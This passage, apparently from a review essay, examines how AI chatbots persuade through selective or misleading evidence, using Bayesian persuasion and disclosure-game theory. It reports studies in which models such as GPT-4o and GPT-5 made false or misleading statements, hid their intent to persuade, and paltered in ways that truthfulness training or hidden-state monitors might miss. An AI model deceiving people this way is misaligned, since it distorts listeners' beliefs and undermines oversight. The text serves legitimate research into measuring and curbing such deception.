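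The judge's average belief in guilt is still 30%, because the judge puts the probability of guilt at 50% for the 60 implicated defendants and 0% for the other 40. The average stays the same for any evidence, provided that the judge knows how the prosecutor selected it and reasons correctly. A judge who expected the evidence to raise the average should already hold the higher belief. The prosecutor gains only because the judge convicts once the probability of guilt reaches 50%, so the evidence needs to be only strong enough to get there.

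Suppose the judge wrongly assumes that the investigation implicates only guilty people. The judge will be certain of guilt in 60 cases and of innocence in 40, so the average belief in guilt rises from 30% to 60%. The prosecutor's reports are the same as before, but they mislead this judge because the judge is wrong about how the prosecutor produced them.

### What it means when listeners move

Listeners' beliefs shifted on average in the persuasion experiments, but this alone doesn't prove that anyone misled them. The rule about averages assumes that the listener's starting belief matches the real frequencies. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, two people who start with different beliefs each expect informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. A one-sided message may move someone who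 underestimates a policy's benefits simply because it contains good evidence.

Conspiracy theories, most of them false, are a better test. When a claim is either true or false, a listener who understands how the speaker selected the evidence should, on average, move towards the truth or not move at all. In the prosecutor example, the well-informed judge's average belief in the guilt of innocent defendants falls from 30% to about 21%, even though the prosecutor is trying to convict them. By the same logic, people who understood how GPT-4o chose its arguments should not, on average, have become more convinced of false theories.

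Instead, participants' belief rose, even when the model was told to be accurate. Either they didn't know how one-sided the evidence was, or they didn't allow for it enough. If they didn't know, that doesn't show they reasoned poorly, because Costello and colleagues told them about the deception only after measuring its effect. A listener who mistakes a persuader for a neutral source will treat its selected facts as a fair sample.

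The argument is harder to apply to the British policy positions, which often have no true answer to move towards. It still applies to the factual beliefs behind an opinion, such as how many children the benefit cap affects.

### Why silence should give a persuader away

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to report whatever the investigation finds, whereas a chatbot can look at the facts before deciding which to mention. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom (in *Good News and Bad News*) separately showed that this freedom can give the speaker no advantage.

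Suppose companies know their products' safety scores, which are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Each company can prove its score or stay silent. If buyers assume that silent companies have the average score of 3, companies with a 4 or 5 will publish theirs. Buyers then realize that the silent ones average 2, so companies with a 3 publish too. The remaining silent companies average 1.5, so those with a 2 publish as well. Only companies with a 1 stay silent, so buyers can infer their score.

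The argument holds only if buyers can verify a score, know that the company has one and distrust silence. People talking to a chatbot usually can't check its claims during the conversation and don't know what evidence it has. In later economic models, speakers can benefit from withholding information when listeners are unsure whether the speaker has any. In the invented vaccine case, the listener would have to notice that the vaccination rate was missing before becoming suspicious.

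People don't distrust silence enough, even in a simple game. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders could disclose or withhold private information, and they disclosed what was favorable and withheld what was unfavorable. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting when a sender disclosed nothing. Jones and colleagues' participants likewise became wary of bad advisers only when they learned the correct answers. Listeners get no such feedback in a single conversation about politics, so a persuader can usually leave things out without arousing suspicion.

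### Measuring whether a message misleads

The most direct test of whether claims mislead is whether listeners know more or less of the truth afterwards. Jones and Bergen describe an experiment by Benton and colleagues in which people used an AI model while making a decision that had a correct answer, with a $30 bonus at stake. With an aggressive model, 56% made the wrong decision, compared with 19% with a helpful one. Because the experiment measured decisions, the experimenters didn't need to judge whether any particular sentence was misleading.

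Researchers can measure beliefs in the same way. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Abdulhai and colleagues apply the idea to conversations between models with their belief misalignment measure from the house-viewing task.

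For political positions, researchers could ask factual questions with known answers before and after the conversation. In the vaccine case, they might ask how likely vaccinated people were to die compared with unvaccinated people. They would need to write the questions in advance and include facts that favor each side, so that the persuader's claims don't determine what the test covers.

Scoring omissions is harder because any short message leaves out almost everything, so somebody has to decide which missing facts matter. One solution is to tell listeners the missing facts afterwards and see how far their beliefs move. Costello and colleagues did something similar for false claims, using a second, corrective conversation. In their first experiment, it lowered belief in the theories by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Supplying missing context instead of rebuttals would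 measure the effect of paltering. But whoever chooses the context can also be one-sided, so it would be safer to have people from both sides agree on it.

Another approach is to label misleading tactics in the text. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (2026) sorts deceptive persuasion into eight strategies. One is to claim a point is right because it matches majority opinion or international trends, and another is to invent a statement from a renowned expert. A fact-checker should catch the invented statement but could pass the appeal to majority opinion if most people do agree.

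Labelling misleading statements separately can reveal differences that a count of falsehoods misses. In the study by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 made false statements in 97% of conversations when arguing for wrong answers, and GPT-5 did so in 96%. Misleading statements appeared in 66% of GPT-4.5's conversations and 84% of GPT-5's. However, human raters agreed less about the "misleading" label than about any other, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

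Jones and colleagues see that disagreement as support for Jones and Bergen's warning that misleading behavior may be hard to monitor and discourage. *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), the published version of Jones and Bergen's review, covers remedies such as training models to be truthful and monitoring their hidden states, the internal activity behind their words. Both remedies could miss paltering if they look only for statements that the model represents as false.

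Asking listeners whether a message was balanced is easy but unreliable. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, where the model was free to lie, participants rated it as about equally unbiased whether it had argued for the conspiracy theory or against it. They also rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them. Experts would be better at noticing what was missing, but a balanced message can still mislead, for example by giving equal space to the evidence for and against a flat Earth.

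How much persuasion a model loses by being truthful also depends on how truthfulness is measured. If being truthful means leaving listeners with more accurate beliefs about the conclusion, a model can't truthfully persuade people of something false, even with accurate claims, so it loses all its persuasion for false conclusions. It loses none for true conclusions, at least until listeners become more certain than the evidence justifies. GPT-4o lost about a third of its persuasion under the accuracy instruction, and would therefore lose more under a standard that also ruled out false impressions.

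### Advocacy that listeners expect

A defense lawyer's closing speech is misleading by some of these measures, yet few people would call it dishonest. Jurors know which side the lawyer is on and also hear from the prosecution. A campaign could reasonably argue that its chatbot, too, may leave opposing arguments to its opponents.

The theory supports this claim if listeners know what the chatbot is doing and allow for it. The British models didn't meet that condition because they hid their intent to persuade. The voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew what the chatbot was doing, but in Canada the two sides' listeners still ended up 10 points apart. Some of that movement may have been reasonable, since a voter who learns about a candidate's real policies has a reason to reconsider. But a listener who knows that a speaker is partisan still doesn't know which facts are missing.

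People are also less likely to expect advocacy from an assistant than from a lawyer. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants who disagreed with it in their first conversation, though it was mostly arguing for correct answers. The researchers suggest that presenting the model as a neutral adviser may have made people rely on it more. An operator who uses that trust to argue one side can't defend the omissions by saying everyone knows advocates are selective.

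Hearing from an opponent helps less reliably than the courtroom comparison suggests. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts find that when speakers provide verifiable information, competition between them may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and well informed, and generally isn't enough if the listener is neither. Kartik and colleagues find cases in which adding a speaker leaves the listener worse off, because each speaker discloses less when disclosure is costly and others may provide the information. A second chatbot arguing the other side would therefore be useful but wouldn't guarantee that the important facts came out.

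A stricter rule for direct questions would help more. An openly partisan chatbot could choose which points to raise, but it would have to answer factual questions fully, even when the answers hurt its case. Rogers and colleagues found that people judge paltering more harshly when it answers a direct question than when the speaker volunteers it. The rule would also make withholding more likely to fail, because the listener would know what to look for and could treat an evasive answer as a bad sign. In the vaccine case, asking how many of the county's residents were vaccinated would expose the false impression.
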